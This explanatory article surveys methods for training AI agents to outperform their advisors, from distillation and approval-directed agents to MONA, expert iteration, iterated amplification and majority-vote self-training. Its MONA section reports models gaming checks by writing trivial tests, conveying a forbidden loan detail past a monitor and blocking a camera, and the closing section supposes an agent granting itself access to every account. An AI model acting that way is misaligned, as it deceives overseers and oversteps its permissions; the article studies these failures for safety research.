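Extrapolation had the highest average every time, but its lead over the mathematics teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 when that teacher had trained longer. So part of the original gain may have come from continuing an improvement the teacher hadn't finished. More reinforcement learning wasn't a full substitute, though, because another 100 steps raised the first mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, while the student reached 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation.

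With a λ of 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then favors tokens with an unusually high ratio of the teacher's probability to the base model's, even when the ratio is high for reasons unrelated to quality. Extrapolation also made responses longer.

Extrapolation can also help when the teacher is a larger model. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3 with extrapolation, compared with 42.6 with ordinary distillation. Extrapolation narrowed the gap, but the student still scored far below its teacher.

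Fang and colleagues compared the two methods independently, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters. With two Qwen3 teachers, extrapolation raised the student's average mathematics score by 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points over ordinary distillation. With a teacher from another model family, MiMo, extrapolation lowered the score from 50.65 to 44.40. One possible reason is that unrelated models differ in style as well as skill, and extrapolation exaggerates both differences. Yang and colleagues had already found that extrapolation works better when the base is an earlier version of the teacher, though developers don't always have access to that version.

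With extrapolation, matching the advisor is no longer the only way to earn reward. The student's extra competence comes indirectly from outcomes. Yang and colleagues' specialists had earned rewards for correct answers and for programs that passed their tests, and the change in their probabilities reflected what they had learned from those rewards. The student extends that change without checking any answers itself, so it cannot detect when it has gone too far.

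## Scoring the agent's action instead of recommending one

An advisor can also help an agent surpass it by scoring the agent's actions instead of recommending actions, because people can sometimes judge an action they couldn't have come up with.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes agents that follow these two kinds of advice in an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action its user would most approve of. The two differ whenever the user would rate another action above the one they would suggest.

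In the two-step example, the advisor recommends left and then x. Suppose it now scores each first action by the payoff it expects if it then chooses x itself. It scores left at 5, middle at 7 and right at 2, so a myopic agent learns to choose middle. After middle, the advisor scores x at 7 and y at 4, so the agent chooses x and gets a payoff of 7.

| Reward for the first choice | left | middle | right | Route the agent learns | Payoff |
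|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 | left, x | 5 |
| Score, if the advisor would choose x next | 5 | 7 | 2 | middle, x | 7 |
| Score, if the best choice comes next | 6 | 7 | 10 | right, y | 10 |

The advisor in the second row gives right a low score only because it expects to choose x there. If the agent went right and tried y, the advisor would see a payoff of 10 and score y accordingly. But the agent has no reason to go right when that action scores 2.

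### When scoring makes no difference

Accurate scores let the agent outperform its advisor only if the advisor recommends an action other than the one it scores highest. If the advisor had compared all three first actions before recommending one, it would have recommended middle, and an agreement reward would also have led to 7.

When an advisor recommends an action that scores below another, it is usually because the advisor couldn't consider every action. Overlooking one of three actions would be careless, but no advisor can consider every possible computer program or page of text.

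In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, and passes over an excellent chess move if Hugh wouldn't see its point.

The arrangement can still produce better decisions than Hugh would make alone. Hugh can spend longer on a rating than on a decision, and can use assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also rate much smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore. Arthur predicts most of the ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to produce them all.

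The simplest rating scheme gives the best action 1 and every other action 0. If Arthur can predict these ratings perfectly, it does exactly what Hugh would instruct, and the score is an exact-match agreement reward.

Such ratings can be dangerous if Arthur is uncertain. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. Crossing is 99% likely to be the best action, so Arthur crosses.

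Graded scores can prevent this. Suppose Hugh would give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for turning back and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so Arthur turns back. An exact-match reward can't express this difference, because it gives every departure from the recommendation the same score.

### Why one step of improvement is safe to take

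The agent that gets 7 has learned the one-step improvement of its advisor's policy. In each state, it picks the action that would be best if the advisor chose every action after that. By the *policy improvement theorem*, this policy is at least as good as the advisor's.

In the proof, the agent takes over from the advisor one step at a time. First the agent makes only the opening choice and the advisor makes the rest. The expected return can't be lower than if the advisor made every choice, because the agent picks the opening that is best when the advisor makes all the later ones. For the same reason, letting the agent make the second choice too can't lower the expected return, and so on until the agent makes every choice.

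Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use an exact version called the performance difference lemma. They state it for costs. For returns it is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\,q_\pi(s_t,a_t) - v_\pi(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here π is the advisor's policy, π′ is the agent's, and *J* is the expected return. The average is over the agent's states and actions, and $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the advisor takes over in state *s*. Each term is the gain from letting the agent act once more before the advisor takes over.

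| Route | Gain from first choice | Gain from second choice | Total gain over the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, y | 5 − 5 = 0 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| middle, x | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 2 |
| right, y | 2 − 5 = −3 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 |

A myopic agent compares only the first gains when choosing its first move, so it goes to the middle. An agent that maximised total gain would accept a loss of 3 to gain 8, and would get the full payoff of 10. With accurate scores of this kind, the myopic agent gets only 7 because its discount factor is zero.

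The guarantee fails if the scores are wrong. Suppose the advisor mistakenly believes that right followed by x earns a reward of 12. It scores right highest at the start and x highest after that, so the agent gets 2. An agent rewarded for agreement would have ignored this belief and got 5.

If every score is within ε of the true value, the agent may choose an action whose true value is up to 2ε below that of the recommended one, since one score can be too high by ε and the other too low by ε. By the lemma, the agent can then end up as much as 2ε*T* worse than its advisor over *T* steps. With 100 steps and scores that are off by at most 0.05, the loss can reach 10. The more actions an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that the advisor overrates.

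### AggreVaTe: measuring what each action costs the expert

Ross and Bagnell turned one-step improvement into a training method called AggreVaTe, short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate". It replaces DAgger's labels with the expert's *cost-to-go*, the total cost from some moment to the end of the episode if the expert finishes the task. After a first round in which the expert performs the task apart from one exploratory action, each episode works like this:

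1. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step.
2. At that step it tries an action, which may be chosen at random.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the episode.
4. The state, the action and the cost from that step onwards join the dataset.

The learner then trains on all the data collected so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, and the process repeats.

Ross and Bagnell scored actions by their consequences mainly to distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Their example is a car learning to drive near a cliff. A method that only counts disagreements with the expert treats driving off the cliff like any other error. It may even favour driving off, because an expert in a falling car would keep going straight, which is easy to imitate. DAgger's training rounds avoid this problem, but choosing the final policy by how rarely it disagrees with the expert could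 still favour one that drives off the cliff.

After enough rounds, with enough data, AggreVaTe produces a policy π that satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon$$

As in DAgger's guarantee, *J* is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. For the best policy available to the learner, ε is the average gap between the cost-to-go of its choices and the lowest possible cost-to-go.

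This guarantee is also relative to the expert, and the learner may do better. The proof starts from the exact difference between the two policies, which compares the learner's action with the expert's. It then replaces the expert's action with the one that has the lowest cost-to-go. The learner's action can be better than the expert's but not better than this one, so the guarantee can't show an improvement over the expert. In the two-step example, a learner with an ε of zero gets 7, but the theorem guarantees only 5.

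AggreVaTe also assumes that the learner could continue as well as the expert. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads to a goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the ridge without trouble, so its cost-to-go is lower there. A learner that can't steer precisely enough will still learn from those costs to choose the ridge, and will fall off, even though it could have managed the safe road.

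The same thing can happen in the two-step example. An agent that can only choose y at the second step would go to the middle, which has a score of 7, and then get 4. The same agent got 6 under an agreement reward. Scores that assume an expert will finish the task can therefore leave a limited agent worse off than imitation would.

AggreVaTe also collects less data per episode. In a 100-step episode, DAgger can collect 100 labels, while AggreVaTe gets one cost. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy first and AggreVaTe to refine it.

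### MONA: asking for a prediction

AggreVaTe can measure what an action is worth by letting the expert finish the task. In MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", the overseer predicts this value instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA at Google DeepMind to prevent some kinds of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They targeted hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward.

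In each state, the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first term is the task's immediate reward, which is often zero until the end. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The discount factor is zero, so training rewards foresight only through the overseer's approval. To train a neural network this way, the researchers split each episode into one-step episodes and then use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

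Two theorems show what MONA could achieve with accurate approval. If the approval equals the expected future return when an expert acts from then on, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert's from every state. This is the policy improvement theorem again, and Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement by comparison. If the approval instead equals the expected future return under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. The theorems don't explain how an overseer could know these values.

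Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | What follows |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could complete. |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent continues | The agent can learn plans that the overseer understands but couldn't carry out. |
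| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack. |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack. |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives resemble ordinary reinforcement learning, except for hacks the simulator can't reproduce. |
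| Has the agent finish the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning. |

The second row of the earlier payoff table is an example of the first method here, and AggreVaTe is close to the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have devised or executed.

More foresight doesn't always make an overseer's scores more useful. Filan (2025) discussed this with Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. An overseer who can't foresee that a trick will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick will disapprove. But an overseer who correctly predicts an attractive result without seeing that a trick produces it might approve. Lindner thought that a person thinking a plan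 through was unlikely to predict the result and miss the trick, but agreed that a prediction market could.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the main language-model experiments, both methods used the same reward for each step and differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

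Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests for its own programs. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, so its program passed by returning the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

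Filan asked why the MONA models didn't also write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner answered that a score for correctness alone wouldn't push the model towards trivial tests, and that the model had no initial tendency to write them. He added that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers didn't try a score for correctness alone, so it isn't clear how much this unintended effect contributed to the result.

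In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only its summary. A monitor penalised the summary for mentioning a personal detail that the decision wasn't supposed to depend on. By design, this detail always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the detail indirectly, which avoided the monitor's penalties and let it make the rewarded decision almost every time. Under MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using the detail.

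The approval seems to have contributed little to this result. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so mentioning the detail earned more reward instead of less. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left the detail out of the summary and conveyed it indirectly, probably because it tended not to mention the detail even before training.

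The kind of approval did matter in another test, where a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. This is similar to the fourth method in the list. The hidden detail returned despite myopic training, because a summary now received more approval if it swayed the fixed model towards the rewarded decision.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that pushed in one box and left the camera alone. A fully myopic agent learned to do the same, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. Without approval, an agent had to plan further ahead to solve the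 task at all.

These experiments don't establish that approval alone can make an agent better than its overseer. In both language tasks, the reward for the last step depended on an outcome, either the tests the program passed or the correctness of the loan decision. In the grid task, the approval came from a policy that already behaved perfectly, so the agent couldn't have done better than it.

### When a learned model gives the approval

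A real overseer won't have perfect values to calculate approval from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced these values in the grid task with the predictions of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second.

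| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it also rarely completed the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The learned-approval figures come from a single run of 1,536 training steps, while the other two rows come from data MONA's developers released, based on runs of about a million steps. The low success rate could be due to poor approval, too little training or both, so we can't tell from this comparison how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

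### Why not let the overseer act?

If an overseer can tell which actions are good, it might seem simpler to let it choose them. A reader raised this question in the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, and listed three things that a MONA agent might learn to do:

1. Pick whatever the overseer would have picked.
2. Pick actions that seem impressive but are useless.
3. Pick clever, useful actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

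The first happens when the overseer's recommendation is already the best action by its own scores, so asking the overseer would work as well as training. The second happens when the overseer overrates some actions, and asking the overseer would then work better than training. Only the third justifies training an agent to surpass the overseer, though a copy of the overseer may still be useful if it is faster or cheaper.

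Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, replied that the experiments looked like the third case. In both language tasks, the agent's true performance rose during training. If the agent and the overseer had started as the same model, they would have performed equally well before training, and any improvement would have put the agent ahead of the overseer.

Shah mentioned two complications. Some of the feedback, including whether the program passed its tests and whether the loan decision was right, didn't come from the overseer. The researchers had also told the agent to act like a bad programmer in the programming task, so that training would have something to improve. The overseer had no such instruction, so it was the stronger of the two. Shah expected the third outcome again with a powerful model that hadn't yet had much training in programming, because it is easy to judge whether a single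 test is correct.

The outside feedback leaves the reader's question open, because rewards for outcomes could account for the whole improvement. The reader proposed a more direct test, comparing the MONA agent with an overseer that chose the actions itself. The overseer could see the results of its actions and undo the bad ones. To find out what the scores contribute, the experimenters would also have to remove the outcome reward from the last step.

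The reader had suggested that an overseer could handle simple tasks alone, such as booking a restaurant table. Shah answered that if asking a language model to choose the actions were enough, someone would have released such a product already. This shows at most that the models of the time were poor at acting, not that they were good at judging.

Shah also thought that an agent could tolerate some bad scores on such a task. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on the menu instead of the booking link, but would then approve of going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. It can recover because the mistake is easy to undo. On the road beside the cliff, a single overrated action could ruin the attempt.

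The case for scoring is strongest when good ideas are hard to produce but easy to recognise. An overseer could generate a few ideas, score them and use the best, but training lets an agent learn from scores on a great many attempts. Lindner gave the example of often reading a student's research proposal and thinking that someone should definitely do it, despite not having been able to come up with it. An agent trained on such judgments might become a much better researcher than the person making them.

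Go is a harder case. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, Move 37, that few people would have considered. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its purpose surprised human experts. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. After it was played, Lee thought about it for a long time and the commentators seemed to see some sense in it. Filan added that some opening moves introduced by AI looked bad to people until they played out about ten more moves. A typical game has around 200 moves, so an overseer who could look a short way ahead might approve of many moves that no human would have suggested.

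In an experiment Filan proposed, a program about as strong as a good amateur would estimate the value of each position, and a second program would learn to play with those estimates as its only approval. Matches between the two would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer by learning from scores alone.

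## Advisors that improve with the agent

A fixed advisor limits what an agent can learn from agreement. If developers rebuild the advisor from the improved agent after each round of training, the agent can keep getting better even though it only copies the advisor.

In the two-step example, the agent first copies the original advisor, which recommends left and x, and gets 5. The advisor then starts comparing actions before recommending one, assuming that the agent will make later choices as it does now. This gives the one-step improvement described earlier: middle at the start, y after left, x after middle and y after right. The agent copies these recommendations and gets 7. When the advisor compares the first actions again, the agent would now choose y after left or right, so the scores change.

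| Round | Advisor's scores for left, middle and right | Route the agent learns | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no comparison | left, x | 5 |
| 2 | 5, 7, 2 | middle, x | 7 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 10 | right, y | 10 |

In every round, the agent is rewarded only for agreeing with the advisor, and it never does better than that round's advisor. The improvement comes between rounds, when the advisor uses the agent's new policy to work out what each action is worth. This is a version of *policy iteration*, a classic reinforcement learning method. Each round of comparison corrects choices one step further from the end of the task, so a task with *T* steps needs at most *T* rounds, provided the advisor compares every action accurately in every state.

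Exploration matters here, although it doesn't help an agent surpass a fixed advisor. In round 2 the agent goes to the middle, so it practises in the position after right only if it explores. Without exploring, it might keep choosing x there. The advisor would then give right a score of 2 again, and the payoff would stay at 7.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Board games have far too many positions for an advisor to compare every action in each of them. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used a search program as the advisor and a neural network as the agent, and called the method *expert iteration*. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player places stones to connect two opposite sides of the board. A round works like this:

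1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. In each position, the search program simulates thousands of continuations and recommends the move it explored most.
3. A new network trains to match the recommendations.
4. The search program uses the new network to decide which moves to explore first.

Each simulation ends in a win or a loss, and later simulations concentrate on moves that have won more often. The network learned to match each move's share of the simulations, much as in policy distillation. A network trained to copy only the recommended move predicted the program's choices about equally well but played slightly worse.

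In the first round, the advisor improved by using the network that had learned to copy it. After further training with DAgger, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search program it had copied, without searching. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, and the new search program won 97% of its games against the old one. With twice as many simulations, the old program would have won only 56% of games against its original version.

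Networks from later rounds comfortably beat the search programs from earlier rounds. The final search program, which had started with only the rules of Hex, won 75.3% of its games against a former champion program, MoHex 1.0, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations.

DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go in AlphaGo Zero, and its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero needed fewer because its network had learned which moves were worth examining.

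The new information in these systems comes from the rules of the game, which determine the position after each move, and from the results of finished games, which indicate which positions are good. The search program uses this information to recommend moves, and the network learns it by training to match those recommendations. Anthony and colleagues point out that, without the step that improves the search program, the version of their method that keeps all its old data is DAgger.

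### Iterated amplification

Many tasks have no clear result to use as a reward. It might take ten years, for example, to find out which of two designs for a city's public transport was better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for such tasks. A person who can't answer a question alone may be able to answer it with several copies of the agent as assistants. One copy could estimate the costs of a transport design and another could look for risks, and the person would weigh their answers. The agent then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

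Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers some questions by asking the agent subquestions and combining its answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing the subquestions and combining the answers.
3. This model, with copies of the agent as assistants, answers many more questions.
4. The agent trains to give these answers by itself.

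The agent's answers are useless at first, so the person can answer only the easiest questions. Once the agent has copied those answers, the person can use the agent to help answer slightly harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks whose right answers they could already compute, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, the goal was to find where an item would end up after, say, 40 applications of a rule for rearranging 64 items. The program would get the agent's answer for the first 20 applications, then use that position as the starting point for the next 20. If the agent can handle up to *k* applications, the program can handle up to 2*k* + 1, because it can look up a single application itself. The program can handle 3 without the agent's help, so the limit can rise from 3 to 7, 15, 31 and finally 63, the largest number in the task.

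Another task was to find the shortest route through a network. The agent learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than an agent trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question. A person would have to supply these examples, so needing fewer of them matters more than the computation for each question, which about doubled.

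Mistakes can build up because the advisor relies on several of the agent's answers at once. If the agent is right 99% of the time about 3 applications, and each doubling needs two right answers, accuracy would fall to about 85% by 63 applications, even if copying added no mistakes. The agent therefore has to be almost perfect on easy questions before it can help the advisor with hard ones.

Unlike expert iteration, the method has no outside measure of success. The way the person divides the question and combines the parts determines what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the agent can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, and they suggest it would be enough for ten copies working together to do 10% better than one. They find this plausible because organisations often outperform individuals,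 and copies of an agent would work together without office politics. The experiments don't test the assumption on realistic tasks, because the program already had a correct way to divide every question.

### Imitation or approval

The agent in these experiments imitated its advisor, but Christiano and colleagues expected that many applications would instead train the agent to maximise a reward learned from the advisor. Christiano gives a reason for preferring this in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it takes ten seconds to stack them. The robot agrees with the person most often if it always knocks the blocks over, which matches the person 5% of the time, whereas slow stacking never does. Minimising reverse KL leads to the same choice,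 since it is about 3.0 for a robot that always knocks the blocks over and infinite for one that ever stacks them slowly.

A person who scored the robot's actions would presumably rate slow stacking above knocking the blocks over, so a robot trained on approval would learn to stack them. A graded-similarity reward might also work, because slow stacking looks more like fast stacking than like knocking them over. But a useful measure of similarity is much harder to define for answers to difficult questions.

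The robot can't represent its advisor's policy, and iterated amplification makes this problem more likely. Each round is supposed to produce a stronger advisor, so an agent of fixed size will eventually have an advisor it can't match.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has argued for imitation. If the agent copied the amplified overseer perfectly in every round, its answers would be those of an enormous tree of people, each consulting others about parts of a question. We can at least reason about how that group would behave. If the agent maximised approval instead, each person in the tree would consult agents that gave whatever answers they expected people to rate highest. People sometimes approve of things because they have been misled, and we don't know what the highest-rated answers would look like.

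Hubinger and Christiano could both be right, because Hubinger's argument is about a perfect copy and Christiano's is about an imperfect one. A real agent will be imperfect, which weakens the case for imitation. But the better an agent becomes at finding highly rated answers, the more likely it is to find ones that exploit its overseer's mistakes. A defender of approval could reply that a capable overseer will need to search for highly rated plans anyway, so developers have to fix those mistakes under either method. Even so, an overseer that runs its own search can decide how many plans to consider and which kinds to avoid.

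Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, also describes a compromise in which a person, Hugh, does the task in a way that an AI system, Arthur, can imitate. Another AI system, Eva, tries to tell which of them produced each attempt. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. In the blocks example, Hugh would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and Arthur could then copy him.

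This works only if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in some shared way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can copy how the other moves. The result may be weaker than either, so Christiano expects the method would still need repeated rounds with a better advisor each time.

### A vote among the agent's own answers

The simplest way to build an advisor from an agent is to ask the agent the same question many times and take the most common answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way. The title is short for "test-time reinforcement learning", because the models train on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses. The most common final answer becomes the recommendation, and each response is rewarded if its final answer matches the recommendation exactly.

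This raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly.

The model votes again throughout training, so its recommendations can improve. What it learns from one question can change its answers to others, and some votes that were wrong at first can become right. On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy ended up more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its initial vote. If the recommendations had come only from that initial vote, a model that copied them perfectly would have been only as accurate as the vote.

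Zuo and colleagues also asked how training could work when most votes were wrong. On the AIME problems, the initial vote was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the correct answers. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the vote and so correctly earned 0. But this doesn't fully explain the improvement, because whenever the vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and any right answer earns 0.

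A later experiment suggests that much of the benefit does not come from learning the right answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every vote on these problems was wrong, yet the model had improved on two other sets of problems.

Part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly. On the easiest questions in one of Zuo and colleagues' benchmarks, a small model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so before training the model may have been running out of tokens before it finished answering.

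### How voting collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward for longer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model at its best did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On a third, larger set, it improved for 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse, while its agreement reward jumped. It had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

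The agent casts all the votes that determine the recommendation, so it can change the recommendation by changing its answers, which it could not do with a fixed advisor. If it gives the same answer to every question, it always agrees with itself and earns the highest possible reward.

A model's reasoning can remain sound even when its final answers are useless. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel, and earned the full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored about the same on programming and general knowledge tests before and after this kind of collapse, probably because most of their reasoning was intact.

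He and colleagues, who include several of TTRL's developers, analysed what happens to a single question. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best policy for the next round gives that answer a probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 30%, and $e^{1/\beta} = 2$. After three rounds, the wrong answer is at about 84% and the right one at about 8%. Actual training takes longer because each round moves only part of the way towards the best policy. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model eventually always gives the answer that won the first vote. Zuo and colleagues' models could do better than their first vote because the majority answer can change when a model trains on many questions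 at once.

In the later experiments, models trained with voting or with any of four rewards based on the model's confidence improved and then declined. Changing the training settings delayed the decline but rarely prevented it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems made more difference. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 128 problems or fewer didn't collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise separate answers to a few problems without changing much else, whereas a large set pushes it to change how it answers in general.

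More votes don't solve the problem, because voting removes only random errors. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 votes is right about 98% of the time, but if the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, made their training more cautious only when the vote was close. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but they acknowledge that a confident wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside information.

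A tool can supply that information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check that can overturn a popular wrong answer in the vote before training reinforces it. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own work on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The expression is hard to find but takes only simple arithmetic to check. The checks became less accurate around step 200, when the model started to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving.

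### What each round has to add

Agents keep improving only if each round's advisor is better than the agent it was built from and the new agent keeps some of the difference. Suppose a search adds 10 points to an agent's performance and the next agent learns 8 of them. The next round then starts 8 points higher. But if the search adds only 2 points and imperfect copying loses 3, the next agent is 1 point worse.

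AlphaGo Zero's developers tested whether each new version of the search program was better by having it play the current one, and switched only if the new version won. Anthony and colleagues lacked the resources for such tests and found that they were unnecessary for Hex.

Shafayat and colleagues expect training with voting to help only as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single answer, and suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop. Once all of the agent's answers agree, the majority answer is no more accurate than any one of them, so voting can't improve the agent further, even if every answer is wrong.

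Iterated amplification is the case where it is hardest to check whether the advisor is better than the agent. Christiano and colleagues could measure this because their test tasks had known answers. But on the transport question, the person would have to judge whether the combined answer was better than the one a single copy would have given.

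## What follows for judges less capable than the agent

The person choosing between transport plans has a problem that will be common if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. A judge who knows less than the agent can reward it for agreeing with the judge's recommendations, but this wastes most of the agent's extra ability. The judge can reward results instead, but the agent may then learn strategies whose real effects the judge can't assess. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor couldn't produce or fully check unaided.

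In the two-step example, suppose the payoffs are figures from a company's accounts, and the judge can't tell how going right and choosing y produces a 10. The plan may be excellent, or y may falsify the accounts and have a true payoff of −10. An outcome reward teaches the agent to go right and choose y either way. If the probability that the 10 is genuine is *q*, the expected true payoff is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. An agreement reward leads to a guaranteed payoff of 5, so the outcome reward is better only if *q* is above 75%. Scores from a judge who expects to choose x next lead to a payoff of 7, which raises the threshold to 85%.

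A judge with help, for example from a second AI system that looks for faults, may recognise more good actions than a judge alone. This gives four main options:

| Reward | Ceiling | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge's recommendation | The judge's own decisions, without the random errors | The agent's extra ability goes to waste, and it copies the judge's consistent mistakes. |
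| Scores from the judge alone | The best actions the judge can recognise as good | The agent finds actions that the judge overrates. |
| Scores from the judge with help | The best actions the judge can recognise with that help | The judge trusts help that is wrong or misleading. |
| Outcomes | The highest result that the measure allows | The agent raises the measured result in a way that the judge wouldn't want and doesn't notice. |

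### The case for accepting a ceiling

An exact-match reward is 0 for any action the judge wouldn't recommend. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers could get more done by giving itself access to every account. Under an outcome reward, whenever the extra access improved a result, the agent would become more likely to take it again. An agreement reward would give it 0 for taking the access as long as the judge wouldn't recommend doing so, even if the judge didn't foresee the plan or understand why it is dangerous.

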